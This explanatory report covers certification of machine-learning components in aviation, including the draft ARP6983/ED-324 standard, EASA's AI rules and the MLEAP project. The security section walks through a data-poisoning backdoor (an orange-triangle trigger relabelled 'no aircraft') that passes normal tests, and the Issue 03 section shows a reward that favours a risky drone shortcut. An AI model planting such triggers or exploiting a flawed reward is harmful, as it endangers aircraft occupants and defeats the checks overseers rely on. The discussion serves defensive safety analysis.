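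A developer can build a safety net only if a reference gives the right answer for every input and there are few enough inputs to check them all. The traffic camera meets neither condition, because its developers have labels for only a sample of the images it might receive and could never list every possible image.

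## The machine-learning standard in draft: ARP6983 / ED-324

The traffic camera's developers have no complete reference to test against, so their evidence has to come from the images they collect, how they train the network, and its results on images it has not seen. None of the established standards explains how to produce that evidence, and the committee writing ARP6983 / ED-324 wants its standard to do so. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes ARP6983 / ED-324 as the first international standard on developing and certifying AI for aircraft and ground equipment. It was still a draft in early December 2026.

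SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 formed a joint committee in 2019, with members from industry, regulators and universities. The main public account of the draft standard is SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on Draft 7 that the committee presented to the FAA in August 2025. Engineers who have worked with the draft describe other parts of it in their papers. The standard's wording may change before publication.

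### What the committee found missing

The committee started with a gap analysis, SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). It compared the standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware with how developers usually build machine-learning systems, and found that three of the standards' assumptions no longer held.

| What existing standards assume | What happens with machine learning |
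| --- | --- |
| Engineers turn their knowledge into requirements and models | Data determine the behaviour |
| People design software and hardware that other people can read and audit | People cannot directly understand the design of the model |
| Source code traces to functional requirements | A training program produces the detailed design, which does not trace to them |

Bezzecchi and colleagues list further concerns from the analysis. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour that ordinary verification may not reveal. Designers and users may be unable to explain an output. Conventional systems also have to deal with a new kind of uncertainty. For example, if the network reports an aircraft with a score of 0.7 out of 1, the software that receives the report needs a rule for handling it.

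*Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compares other standards and guidelines with the committee's objectives and finds that only three cover more than half of them. This supports the case for a new document, although a comparison against the committee's own list was likely to favour the committee's draft. The committee also drew on work from outside aviation, including UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, and AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a trained component is safe.

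The committee's second publication was a taxonomy, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024). In 25 pages it classifies the AI techniques that developers might use in aircraft and air traffic systems, with most attention to supervised learning. It gives the committee a fixed vocabulary for stating which techniques a standard covers. The taxonomy contains no guidance, objectives or safety considerations, so it does not determine whether a technique may be used in flight.

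### The machine learning constituent

The established standards assign an assurance level to each item of software or hardware. A trained model is hard to fit into this scheme because its behaviour also depends on the processing around it. For example, the traffic camera's software might shrink each image and adjust its brightness before passing it to the network, then discard any detection with a low score. If a programmer changed how the software shrinks images, the same weights could start to miss distant aircraft.

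The draft therefore groups one or more models with the data processing they need and calls the result a machine learning constituent (MLC), "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". It can take two forms:

- **A container of items.** If a programmable chip runs the camera's network and a separate processor prepares the images, the constituent contains a hardware item and a software item.
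- **Part of an item.** A small network that recommends a cruising altitude could be a few functions inside a much larger program. The constituent is then only that part of the program.

The constituent is a new layer between the system and its items. ARP4754B and the safety assessment still apply above it, and DO-178C and DO-254 still apply below it. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare this to the guidance for integrated modular avionics, in which several aircraft functions share the same computers. That guidance also adds a layer without replacing the standards above and below it.

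### The W-shaped life cycle

Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements running down one side and tests up the other. The draft has two Vs side by side, which form a W. Developers produce and check the trained model in the first V and put it on the aircraft's computers in the second. For the traffic camera, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. **Requirements and architecture.** The system's engineers allocate requirements to the constituent, such as detecting a light aircraft at 2 nautical miles in daylight in at least 90% of images. The developers check that these requirements are correct and complete.
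2. **Data management.** The developers set quality criteria for the images, collect and label them, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. **Model design.** They choose a type of network, train it on the first set and tune it on the second.
4. **Model verification.** They check the data, the description of the image processing and the trained network against their requirements. This completes the first V.
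5. **Model description.** They write down exactly what the trained network computes, including every weight and operation.
6. **Implementation.** Programmers and hardware engineers build what the description specifies, following DO-178C or DO-254.
7. **Integration.** The developers confirm that the finished constituent still behaves like the trained network, then test it in the camera system and on the aircraft.

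The first V supplies evidence that the weights are good, which DO-178C lacks. This evidence comes from steps 2 to 4, before anyone writes the airborne code.

The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It treats sensors, graphics processors and memory as hardware that fails at random. Correctness is judged against the requirements, so a network can make mistakes and still be correct. If the requirements allow the camera to miss 10% of images, a network that misses 8% is correct. Developers can also ship a model with open problem reports, which record known defects, such as poor performance on white gliders.

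This keeps the trained model within the existing distinction between software errors and hardware failures, but it relies heavily on the 10% figure. Someone must show that a camera with that miss rate still meets the aircraft's safety target, as Pai did for the No Entry sign. Otherwise, a network can be officially correct but too unreliable for the job.

### What counts as good data

NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) wrote *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* for the FAA and the standards committees. The paper describes in detail what evidence the data should provide and identifies several properties that a data set needs. Like the committee's draft, it mainly covers networks trained by supervised learning and then frozen.

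| Property | Meaning | A traffic-camera data set that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | The data suit the intended use and conditions | Photographs of parked aircraft taken from the ground |
| Completeness | The data cover the valid combinations of conditions | Plenty of haze and plenty of dusk, but no hazy dusk |
| Accuracy | Measurements and labels are right | Distant aircraft labelled as birds |
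| Representativeness | Conditions appear in their true proportions | Half the images show snow, for an operator in Spain |

The last property can conflict with good training practice. Suppose only 1% of the images the camera takes contain an aircraft. A network trained on a representative set could be right 99% of the time by always answering "no aircraft". Developers often avoid this with a balanced set, in which half the images contain an aircraft. Agogino and colleagues accept that such a set is biased and consider the bias useful for classification. But they also want the training, validation and test sets to match the distribution of the operating environment, which a balanced training set cannot literally do.

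The test set, at least, should match the conditions in service. Suppose the network detects 99% of aircraft and gives a false detection in 2% of empty images. On a test set where half the images contain an aircraft, 98% of its detections are real. In service, where only one image in 100 contains an aircraft, real detections occur in 0.99% of all images and false ones in 1.98%, so a third of its detections are real.

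Developers must also keep the test images independent of the training images. Earlier examples had 300 images from each encounter, so a random split that puts 80% of images in the training set would leave about 60 from each encounter for the test. The network would be tested on the same aircraft, against the same clouds, that it saw in training. Developers can avoid this by keeping all the images from one encounter, and preferably from one flight, in the same set.

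### Testing the trained model

Agogino and colleagues treat generalisation and robustness as the two main properties of a trained model. They assess generalisation by comparing the model's performance on its training data with its performance in service, which must be estimated from a test set. If one network misses 0.1% of aircraft in training and 4% in the test, while another misses 1.5% and 2%, the first has probably memorised its training examples, and the second is the better choice despite its worse training score.

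Robustness is harder to define. Agogino and colleagues found different definitions in earlier guidance. In some documents, a robust model gives nearly the same output when its input changes slightly, while in another, a robust system maintains its performance in all foreseeable conditions. A network that always misses white gliders against cloud, with or without a little noise in the image, is robust in the first sense but not the second. A standard that requires robustness has to choose a definition, or an applicant could pick whichever one its network meets.

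Traceability remains an open problem, according to NASA. Developers can easily link an input such as airspeed or altitude to a condition in the operational design domain, but images are a known gap. Measures of model performance also do not readily translate into safety objectives. Pai, who co-wrote the NASA report, later proposed the fault-tree method to connect the two.

### Does the aircraft run the model that was tested?

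Developers usually train a network on powerful computers with software that would be impractical to certify, then run it on a small avionics processor. The two versions can give different answers because of rounding and different approximations for functions such as the exponential. The draft requires developers to show that the implementation preserves the trained model's semantics, meaning what it computes. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that developers cannot show this by checking software and hardware items one at a time, and have to assess the model once it is integrated.

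One solution is to repeat every test on the avionics computer. Another is to reproduce the training software's arithmetic bit for bit, which is expensive and works only for one version of that software. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, propose a method between these extremes in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*.

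Their main example is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight from 20 inputs, each sampled 16 times. On 4,288 test samples, its average error was 0.053 on the scale of the network's output, below the 0.07 the designers allowed. If the avionics version's output never differs from the trained version's by more than ε, its average error is at most 0.053 + ε, so it meets the requirement as long as ε is no more than 0.017.

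The team made similar calculations for seven other measures of performance and took the smallest result, which came from the coefficient of determination, R². This measures how much of the variation in the true weight the estimates account for. The trained network scored 0.841 and had to score at least 0.83, which gave a permitted difference of 0.008. The engineers could then check the avionics version against the trained version without needing the true weights.

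| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point, on the avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

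The result for the 32-bit version is convincing because its largest difference is about 10,000 times smaller than the limit. The limit itself is less secure because the formula for R² uses the network's bias, which is its average error with positive and negative errors cancelling out. This works only if the rounding differences are unrelated to the network's errors.

Suppose a network's errors alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, so its bias is zero and its mean squared error is 0.01. If rounding moves each error 0.01 further from zero, the mean squared error rises to 0.0121, but the same formula gives only 0.0101. In the worst case for the helicopter network, the permitted difference would fall from 0.008 to about 0.003, leaving the 16-bit floating-point version with no clear margin.

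The comparison also covers only the test samples. If 4,288 independent samples all stay within the limit, then by the 3/n rule we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.07% of inputs exceed it. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may be inadequate for this purpose and suggest that the model description should state an acceptable probability of exceeding the limit.

Tiny differences can matter more when a network makes a yes-or-no decision. If the traffic camera reports an aircraft at scores of 0.5 or above, a difference of 0.001 can turn a score of 0.5003 into a missed detection. Valot and colleagues recalculate a classifier's accuracy for a range of possible differences and find the largest that keeps the accuracy acceptable.

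### How exact the description must be

The size of the differences depends partly on how much the model description specifies. Valot and colleagues define four levels:

- **Level 0** gives the mathematics, as a textbook would.
- **Level 1** adds the number formats and what happens when a result does not fit. An 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so adding 1 to 127 needs a rule.
- **Level 2** adds the order of every operation and the approximations to use.
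- **Level 3** adds how the processor carries out each step, including its rounding, so that the outputs can match exactly.

The team used ONNX, a widely used open file format for neural networks. ONNX does not meet level 1 because it does not define what happens when results are out of range and leaves out important details of some operations. A working group is preparing a stricter version for safety-related uses. None of the code generators the team considered could handle the weight estimator's main type of layer, so the engineers rebuilt it by hand in SCADE, a tool for designing safety-critical software. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) develops the same application further.

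Larger networks may need special chips, and a program called a compiler must convert each network into instructions for the chip. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, studied an open-source design for a chip that multiplies matrices. Its usual compiler changes the network so many times that engineers would struggle to trace the result. The team wrote a simpler compiler that saves the output of each step for inspection, and used it to run a small image-recognition network in simulation.

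That chip stores inputs, weights and outputs as 8-bit integers. The helicopter weight estimator failed even with 12-bit integers, so it would probably fail on this chip unless its developers retrained it for 8-bit integers. Developers who choose the chip only after training the network may have to go back to the first V.

### What the first issue leaves out

The standard's first issue covers crewed and uncrewed airborne systems, and ground systems for air traffic management. It limits this coverage according to how the model learns and how serious a failure would be.

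| Example | Covered? |
| --- | --- |
| A camera network that warns pilots of traffic, at level C | Yes |
| A new version of that network, retrained on the ground and frozen again | Yes, with new evidence |
| The same network steering an aircraft with nobody on board, at level A | No, because of the level |
| A network that keeps learning in flight, at any level | No |
| A frozen network trained by reinforcement learning, at any level | No |

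Developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the document if the assessment assigns a level above C or the equivalent levels for ground systems. The committee describes this limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. The committee also excludes online learning for a similar reason, and scales the objectives to the severity of a failure. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the members, who include regulators, have not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

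The caution is reasonable because nobody has much experience with trained models in certified aircraft. At level C, a flaw in the new method should not by itself cause a catastrophe. But the limit excludes many of the functions that would let an aircraft fly without a pilot. Developers of those functions will have to agree on a method with the regulator, perhaps based on run-time assurance.

The first issue also leaves out human factors, so it can help a developer show that the camera detects enough aircraft, but not that a pilot will notice the warning, understand it and react in time. A subgroup is studying what people need from AI systems and how assurance could address those needs. EUROCAE plans to publish the assessment as report ER-43.

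### Deliberate attacks

Information security is the most disputed omission. In Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), the trade body's cybersecurity subcommittee warned that the committee's work guarded against unintentional errors but not deliberate ones. It named four threats:

- In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data to change what the model does.
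- A related attack introduces a bias into the output without taking over the whole model.
- An attacker may extract a deployed model and study it to influence later training.
- An attacker may also create conditions in which the system never calls on the model at all.

Poisoning is particularly hard to detect under a standard that relies on test results. Suppose an attacker takes 100 of the 200,000 images in the traffic camera's training set, adds an orange triangle to the aircraft in each, and changes the labels to "no aircraft". The network may learn to ignore any aircraft with an orange triangle. No test image contains one, so the measured miss rate stays the same, and the developer could still meet every performance requirement. To prevent this, the developer would have to control who can change the images and labels, and check both before training.

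The association accepts that existing aviation security standards may help protect the software on the aircraft, but finds them insufficient for the data and computers used in training. It urged the committee to include protections for both in the first issue. It warned that without these protections, applicants may be unable to show that their systems are secure, in which case regulators could not approve those systems.

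WG-114 approved a security subgroup in July 2025, 17 months after the warning, and the subgroup was still writing its charter in August. It plans to produce a EUROCAE Report assessing the concerns, not a standard, so applicants who use the first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324 will have to propose their own protection for training data.

### Evidence about the process or the product

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a more basic concern, which is that the draft emphasises how developers build a model over evaluation of the model they deploy. The agency has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and demonstrate on the deployed system. These characteristics overlap considerably with the draft and with NASA's list.

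| Subject | Draft ARP6983 / ED-324 | NASA's list | FAA's characteristics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating conditions | Requirements allocated to the constituent | A checked description of the domain, including its extremes | Behaviour inside and outside the domain |
| Data | Quality, collection, preparation and division into sets | Relevance, completeness, accuracy and representativeness | Completeness across all valid inputs |
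| Performance | Trained model meets its requirements | Measures linked to the aircraft function and its safety | Precision, expected error and level of confidence |
| Small changes in input | Stability and robustness | Robustness within stated limits | Sensitivity |
| Architecture | Logical design of the constituent | Also monitors and fallback functions | None listed |
| Finished implementation | Preserves the trained model's behaviour | Keeps its performance on the test data | Evidence from the deployed system |

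Good process records cannot replace measurements, because two teams could follow the same steps and produce networks that miss 1% and 5% of aircraft. But measurements are only reliable if the process is sound. A team that lets test images into the training set will report a miss rate far too low. The committee told the FAA that its approach is based on performance. The draft requires both kinds of evidence, so the disagreement is mostly about which should count for more.

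The FAA's list also has a weakness, because it defines intended behaviour as the model's output for inputs inside the operational design domain, and unintended behaviour as its output for inputs outside. By that definition, the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow was behaving as intended even when it labelled an ordinary picture of a dog in snow as a wolf. The applicant would have to catch the mistake through the error measurements, and could do so only if the test set contained enough such pictures.

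NASA's researchers suggest methods that do more than measure average error. In adaptive stress testing, for example, a program varies the simulated conditions to find those that make the system fail. The researchers also recommend covering edge and corner cases, which lie at the limits of the operating conditions. For the camera, these might include a small aircraft at maximum range and one that is also in haze at dusk. But their report does not address how much evidence is enough at each level of criticality. The draft does vary its objectives with the level, though the performance figures still have to come from each system's own requirements.

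### A moving publication date

In December 2023, about 40 members met in Brazil, with more than 100 others online, to work on draft 5B. SAE Update (2024) reported excellent progress in resolving conflicting views. SAE's first ballot closed on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee finished Draft 7 at a meeting in Brussels. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from members and non-members between 1 August and mid-September. SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026.

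The publication date has slipped twice. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for 31 December 2025. By August the committee's target was June 2026. In June 2026, workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, titled *AI-based Tooling* (2026), gave the end of 2026. In early December, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a meeting on 7 December. The reports on human factors and security had the same target date.

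The document's name has also become more modest. In 2022 its SAE number was AS6983, for an aerospace standard, but it is now ARP6983, a recommended practice. EUROCAE consulted on it as a "process standard" for products implementing AI, but now lists it as "considerations" for systems implemented with machine learning. The new title is more accurate because the first issue covers only one branch of machine learning.

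Three supporting reports are due on 30 June 2027. One will examine what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning, which the committee hopes to include in a second issue. The others will contain supporting information and use cases that show how to apply the standard. The committee had planned to publish the use cases in the second quarter of 2026, alongside the first issue. Even if the committee meets its latest dates, early users will work without the use cases for six months.

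That delay matters to EASA, whose main concern, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is whether the standard will be ready in time to support the AI rules the agency is writing. EASA also wants the standard to reflect a wide range of industry practice, drawn from several use cases and current certification projects, and to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems.

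## EASA's proposed requirements for AI trustworthiness

EASA's AI rules would set the requirements, and the industry consensus standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, would give developers one way to meet them. The rules therefore determine what the standard has to achieve. If EASA required an estimate of a network's error rate on unseen inputs and the standard contained no method for producing one, a developer could follow the standard in full and still not win approval.

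EASA published the first part of its proposal on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Most of the technical thinking behind it is in the agency's concept papers, which contain objectives that EASA expects to turn into rules. EASA published Issue 02 of the series, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024. It is not binding, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, much as the FAA used an issue paper for the Collins altitude function. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying earlier concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for product features that the ordinary rules do not cover.

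### From the AI Act to an aircraft

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on subjects such as risk management, data, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Under Article 108, the European Commission must take these requirements "into account" when it makes aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. EASA prepares those rules. Aircraft manufacturers do not have to comply with Section 2 directly.

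The table follows one requirement down to the traffic camera. The wording in the last three rows is illustrative.

| Text | What it might require of the camera's images | Who has to follow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act | Data are relevant and sufficiently representative | The Commission, when making aviation rules |
| EASA's rules | The images cover the declared operating conditions | Every applicant, once the rules are final |
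| Industry standard | A procedure for specifying, collecting and checking images | Applicants who choose that method |
| Developer's data requirements | At least 300 encounters in haze at dusk | The development team |

Taking a requirement into account is a weaker duty than applying it, so EASA has some freedom to fit the Act to existing aviation practice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* extends the same duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation and leaves aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures in place. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Two of the seven articles concern aerodromes, which EASA had previously treated as outside the areas named in Article 108.

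EASA divided the work into general rules and their adaptation to each part of aviation. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from aircraft design to ground handling. NPA 2025-07 contains the general rules, which cover AI that assists people or works with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal includes both supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabelled examples. The proposal is therefore broader than the first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324, and a developer using unsupervised learning would need another means of compliance.

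The group that helped to write the proposal included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. EASA opened the consultation for three months, but comments did not close until March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026 but still to come, would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Until then, the traffic camera's developers could read what EASA generally expects of an AI system, but not how the rules for large aeroplanes would change.

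### What each AI level leaves to the person

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by the relationship between the system and its user. The levels below follow a paper EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September. The subdivisions come from mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the latest concept paper.

| Level | The person's part | The traffic camera at this level |
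| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No direct contact with the AI, which is not linked to any decision | Counts passing aircraft for later study |
| 1A | Makes every decision, with better information | Draws a box around traffic |
| 1B | Makes every decision, with help in choosing | Suggests a left turn |
| 2A | Oversees an AI that acts towards the person's goal, and can override it | Turns the aircraft while the pilot watches |
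| 2B | Shares a goal and an understanding of the situation with the AI | Divides lookout and steering with the pilot as the workload changes |
| 3A | Watches from a distance and steps in when alerted | Steers a drone and calls an operator if its view is blocked |
| 3B | None | Steers a drone that nobody is watching |

FOR-DEC AI, a product from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, is near level 1B. It helps a crew compare options and identify what is uncertain. Ryan reports that it was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September.

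The AI level is separate from the development assurance level. A 1A display on an airliner might need assurance level C, while a 3B drone over an empty field might need a lower one. EASA adjusts its objectives to both levels, so a system can require demanding human-factors work and modest software work, or the reverse.

EASA writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and calls for a clear and workable role that includes training, alerting, override and recovery. That role also affects the technical requirements. In the glider example, the camera had to detect the glider at 12,340 feet. If an operator needs 10 seconds to understand the alert and approve the turn, the camera must detect the glider 3,380 feet farther away, at 15,720 feet. Adding the approval step without improving the camera would make the drone less safe.

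People also adjust to what they are supervising. If a camera misses one aircraft in 1,000 and a pilot meets conflicting traffic once a week, the pilot will see a miss about once in 19 years, which is hardly enough experience to stay alert for the next one. EASA recognises that people may trust a system too much or too little. A pilot who rarely has to search the sky may also become worse at it, and EASA's ethics objectives include this risk of de-skilling, according to Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

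EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools used on the ground. Suppose a tool marks possible dents in photographs of an aircraft. If an inspector examines the whole aircraft independently, the tool may not need qualification. If the inspector looks only at the marked places, nobody checks for the dents the tool missed, and EASA would want the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk, even though a person is still in the loop.

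### Learning assurance and the operational domain

EASA calls its replacement for ordinary development assurance "learning assurance". In a 2021 paper quoted in Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), the agency argued that assurance should shift to the correctness and completeness of the data and to the learning process and its verification. It said the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on data it has not seen. Learning assurance follows the same W-shaped life cycle as the draft industry standard.

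Since no one can trace a network's weights to requirements, EASA relies heavily on the declared operating conditions. It distinguishes the operational domain, which applies to the whole system, from the operational design domain (ODD), which describes the conditions for the AI part in more detail. According to mefby, the newest concept paper calls the pair a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace a camera system's detection of an aircraft to a particular requirement can still check whether the image came from conditions the developer had declared and tested.

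That only helps if the testing covers the declared conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps within the ODD, and suggests dividing the ODD into blocks, called hypercubes, to check how much data falls in each. With five conditions, each split into ten ranges, the camera's ODD has 100,000 blocks. One image in each would show that no block is empty, but not that the camera works there. Showing a miss rate below 1% in every block, with 95% confidence for each, would take about 300 independent encounters per block without a miss, or about 30 million in all.

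Adding conditions quickly makes the method impractical. Ten conditions with ten ranges each give 10 billion blocks, and a camera taking ten images a second would need almost 32 years to put one image in each, even if no two images fell in the same block. Developers can remove blocks that describe impossible combinations, such as a high sun at midnight, but they still have to argue that neighbouring blocks are similar enough for evidence from one to apply to another.

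EASA also separates two properties that other standards combine as robustness. A model is stable if it behaves consistently on regular inputs, and robust if it keeps working on adverse ones, such as edge cases, unusual images or deliberate attacks. For the camera, stability would mean that an aircraft detected in one clear image is still detected in the next, and robustness that it is still detected with rain on the lens.

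EASA's explainability objectives depend on who needs the explanation. A pilot needs a short reason at the right moment, perhaps that glare has reduced the camera's range to one mile. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need technical information about how the model reached its output, most of which a pilot could not use in flight. Developers also have to test whether an explanation reflects what the network does, because a convincing explanation can be wrong. For example, it might highlight an animal's ears when a classifier that distinguishes dogs from wolves relies mostly on snow in the background.

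After approval, EASA expects operators and developers to detect and manage falling performance, data drift, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour.

### A simple generalisation bound

Christensen and colleagues list quantifiable generalisation bounds among the evidence EASA expects. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model could perform on new data than on the data used to measure it. One of the simplest is

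true error ≤ measured error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)],

where n is the number of independent examples, N is the number of networks the developer might have ended up with, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. It holds for all N networks at once, so the developer may choose among them after seeing the results. The examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs in service.

If the network is fixed before the test, N is 1 and the bound is useful. But training chooses among every possible setting of the weights. A network with 10 million 32-bit weights has 2^320,000,000 possible settings. The table shows the largest gap between the measured and true error for 200,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

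| What the developer could choose | Largest gap, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| One network, fixed before the test | 0.27 |
| Any of 1,000 finished networks | 0.50 |
| Any setting of 13,305 weights, as in one ACAS Xu network | 86 |
| Any setting of 10 million weights | 2,355 |

An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the last row gives no information. Reducing that gap to one percentage point would take about 1.1 trillion independent images.

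The bound is loose because it has to hold for the worst network that training could have produced. One setting of the weights may memorise all 200,000 images and guess on every new one, so its training error would be zero and its true error very high. Training usually finds much better networks, but the formula does not account for that.

More refined bounds use an estimate of the trained network's complexity. Suppose a developer could compress the network to 10,000 bits without changing its answers, using a format chosen before training. There are only 2^10,000 such files, so the bound on the gap falls to about 13 percentage points. Small networks are easier to compress to a few bits, so their bounds tend to be tighter.

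In practice, the developer of a large network can set aside some images for testing and, after training, use the first row of the table. This gives a valid bound for a network of any size, but only on its average error. If no more than 0.2% of 200,000 test images show gliders, the camera could miss every glider and its error rate would rise by at most 0.2 percentage points. The formula also requires more images than necessary when errors are rare. It needs about 15 billion images to limit the gap to one in 100,000, while the rule for error-free tests needs about 300,000 to show an error rate below one in 100,000.

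### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned a two-year project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) to find out how developers could meet its hardest objectives. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report*, published the results in May 2024. The partners were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that specialises in verifying AI. They used three applications:

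- a speech recogniser that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, with a target of 10% wrong words
- an image system that finds damage on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy
- neural networks that reproduce the ACAS Xu tables

The team obtained precise generalisation bounds for moderately sized networks, which gave some confidence that the performance seen in testing would continue, but the bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. Galibert and colleagues also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights are negatively correlated with generalisation. A developer who chose the network with the best score on such a measure could pick the one that performs worst on new data.

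They recommend supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation and conformal prediction. In conformal prediction, a developer uses a separate set of labelled examples to work out how many answers the system must offer to include the right one, say, 95% of the time. The damage detector might report "dent or lightning strike" for an unclear mark. The guarantee is again an average, and it depends on new photographs resembling the labelled examples.

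It was also hard to assess whether a data set was complete and representative. The team identified more than 15 factors that affect this and reviewed more than 80 references, but none of the methods they tested could isolate even a subset of the factors. Some methods gave useful information about tables of numbers and images, but the experiments on speech data were not helpful. An expert still has to interpret the output, so EASA's completeness objective currently depends more on judgement than its wording suggests.

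Proofs of robustness mostly worked only for small changes to individual inputs. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, a proof that the camera still detects an aircraft when every pixel changes by up to two shades covers about 10^6,990 images, a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^24,082 possible. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so proofs over the whole input range are more realistic. The team suggests combining proofs with statistical tests and expert judgement.

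Its criticism of performance targets may be the most useful result for an engineer. Standard measures such as accuracy do not show whether the system does its job, or how serious the remaining errors are. If the system gets 10% of words wrong and the errors are independent, a ten-word instruction has only a 35% chance of being entirely right. Changing "left" to "right" could cause an accident, but it counts as one wrong word, just like changing "please" to "police", which may not matter. A requirement would have to set separate limits for the words that affect the aircraft's path.

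### Proposed Issue 03

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, none of which NPA 2025-07 covers.

For reinforcement learning, mefby reports that developers would have to justify the scenarios used in training, as they justify the data in supervised learning. Good scenarios will not help if the reward is wrong. Suppose a delivery drone loses one point for every second of flight and 1,000 points for coming too close to another aircraft. A short cut through a gliding area saves 20 seconds but has a 1% chance of a close encounter. It saves 20 points and loses 10 on average, so the reward favours taking it. The reward therefore needs the same review as a safety requirement, and developers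 need to justify its penalties in terms of acceptable risk.

Symbolic AI draws conclusions from stored facts and rules. EASA distinguishes it from ordinary software because the program works out its own chain of inferences, so programmers have not written down every result. For example, a program that recommends diversion airports might store the facts that an aircraft needs 1,500 metres of runway and that a nearby airport has 2,000. If nobody has recorded that the airport closes at night, the program could wrongly recommend it at night, even though each step is logical. An investigator could follow the chain and find the missing fact, which is much harder with a neural network. It is still difficult to show in advance that the stored knowledge is complete.

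The paper also covers large language models, classed as a mixture of techniques. Mefby reports that developers could use existing models under strict limits on criticality, with careful evaluation of their performance. EASA still does not consider it possible to certify artificial general intelligence, meaning a system not confined to a specific job.

Level 3 raises a harder legal question, because Article 14 of the AI Act calls for effective oversight by people. The paper proposes two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system imitates the person who would otherwise be overseeing the system.

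Neither arrangement handles missed detections well. If a camera misses a glider, the remote operator gets no alert, and an automatic overseer, like a run-time monitor, cannot detect the miss either. Delegated oversight is also hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of Article 14, since the overseer is not a person. The Commission only has to take that article into account in aviation rules, so EASA may have enough room to allow delegation, but it would be interpreting "human oversight" very broadly.

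The paper also proposes letting developers request an assurance level one step lower if their AI system has a net safety benefit. An EASA board would decide, and mefby reports that the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a fixed minimum. The traffic camera could benefit greatly, because moving from level C to level D would remove the DO-178C objectives that a network cannot meet.

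There is a good case for such credit. If a pilot sees half of all conflicting aircraft and a camera independently detects 90%, together they catch 95%. Even if the pilot relies on the camera and now sees only 30%, the total is 93%, far better than the pilot's original 50%. But if the camera never detects white gliders, the chance of spotting one falls from 50% to 30%. Glider pilots would then face more danger even though the average had improved, so EASA's board would need results for each kind of traffic as well as the total.

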